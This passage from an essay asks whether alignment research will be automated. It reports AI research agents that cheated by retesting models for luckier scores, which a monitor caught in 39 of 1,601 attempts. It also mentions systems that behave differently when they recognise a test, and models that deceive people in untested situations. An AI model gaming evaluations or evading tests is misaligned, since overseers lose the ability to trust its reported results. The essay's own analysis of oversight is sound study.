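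A better test of the value of expertise, in the same experiment, compared 30 new runs that started from the human ideas with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no clear difference. However, all the agents first read a survey of published research, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy built on one established approach. In a single trial without the survey, the share of the gap they closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Published research evidently helped the agents more than further advice from individual experts did.

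The agents also needed supervision. A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, an agent retested the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but they warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Chen and colleagues narrowed their claims after first publishing the work. The original version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, called the benchmarks objective. The later paper limits its title to well-characterised failures and describes the benchmarks as chosen in advance, which is more accurate because people still chose them.

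### Research that nobody can check by experiment

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people judge the results. In the first, researchers try to improve a number, such as a benchmark score. The second resembles ordinary science. People have to decide whether an experiment was useful and what it means, but they can test rival explanations with further experiments or check the mathematics. The third is conceptual research, where people can only judge a claim by thinking and arguing about it.

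He expects AI to automate research more easily where people can judge the results with experiments or formal methods. Developers can train a system on reliable judgements, and even without such training they can notice its mistakes and improve it. The automated researchers fit this argument well, because they succeeded at work that could be judged this way.

Conceptual alignment work includes identifying new threats, planning how to supervise systems smarter than people, and judging whether the evidence for a system's safety is good enough. There is usually no exact model of the problem and no easy way to check an answer. Data are scarce because the field is young and has few experts. These experts often disagree about which existing research is good, so anyone who wanted to train an AI to match the best researchers would first have to decide whose judgement to follow.

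Conceptual expertise might therefore be the last kind that AI replaces. But Carlsmith doesn't think the difficulty of checking is purely good for experts, because people also have a poor record of settling conceptual questions. He hopes automated experiments will improve ways of checking conceptual work, for example by testing whether AI systems can help people judge arguments. Some questions also become testable as models improve. For example, research on supervising advanced AI was mostly theoretical at first, but researchers can now run experiments on it.

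In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider what happens if developers automate this work before anyone can check it well. They set aside the possibilities that an AI sabotages the research or that nobody finds a solution. Even then, they argue, the research could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, leading developers to wrongly believe that the next system is safe.

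More reviewers help only if they make different mistakes. If five reviewers each have an independent 30% chance of missing an error, all five will miss it about 0.2% of the time. If they all miss the same errors, the chance that all five miss one is still 30%. AI reviewers with similar training may well miss the same errors, and so may people who learned from the same small literature.

### The case for resemblance and the case against

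The strongest argument that alignment work resembles the durable domains is that it seems to be dividing between agents and people in the same way as SAT solving and software verification. Agents search for training methods, much as they search for proofs, while people define the failures, choose the tests and decide whether to trust the result. The harm a mistake could do gives developers a reason to keep people in those roles, and there are few good examples for training a replacement. If this division lasts, alignment researchers will write fewer fixes and spend more time on specifications and evaluations, but their knowledge of how systems fail will still be valuable.

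The strongest argument that alignment work doesn't resemble the durable domains is that it has no agreed measure of success. A SAT solver either proves a formula unsatisfiable or fails to, and surveyors can measure how far a reconstructed wall is from the real one. Alignment researchers have benchmarks for particular failures but no accepted way to combine them into a judgement that a system is safe. A method can eliminate most of the failures on a deception benchmark while the model still deceives people in situations nobody tested.

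Unlike photographs or formulas, the systems under study can also react to being tested, as the blackmail experiment showed. Alignment researchers therefore have to measure a property they have not fully defined, in systems that may behave differently when they recognise a test and whose design may change the following year.

This second case is stronger for most alignment work. The resemblance is closest for proofs about the software that confines an AI, and fairly close for known failures with good benchmarks, where agents are already taking over the search for fixes. For the rest, the lack of a measure might protect researchers' jobs, because nobody can train a replacement without a score, but it would not show that their expertise was any good. An alignment theory could last simply because nobody has found a way to test it, whereas boosted trees lasted because they kept winning tests.
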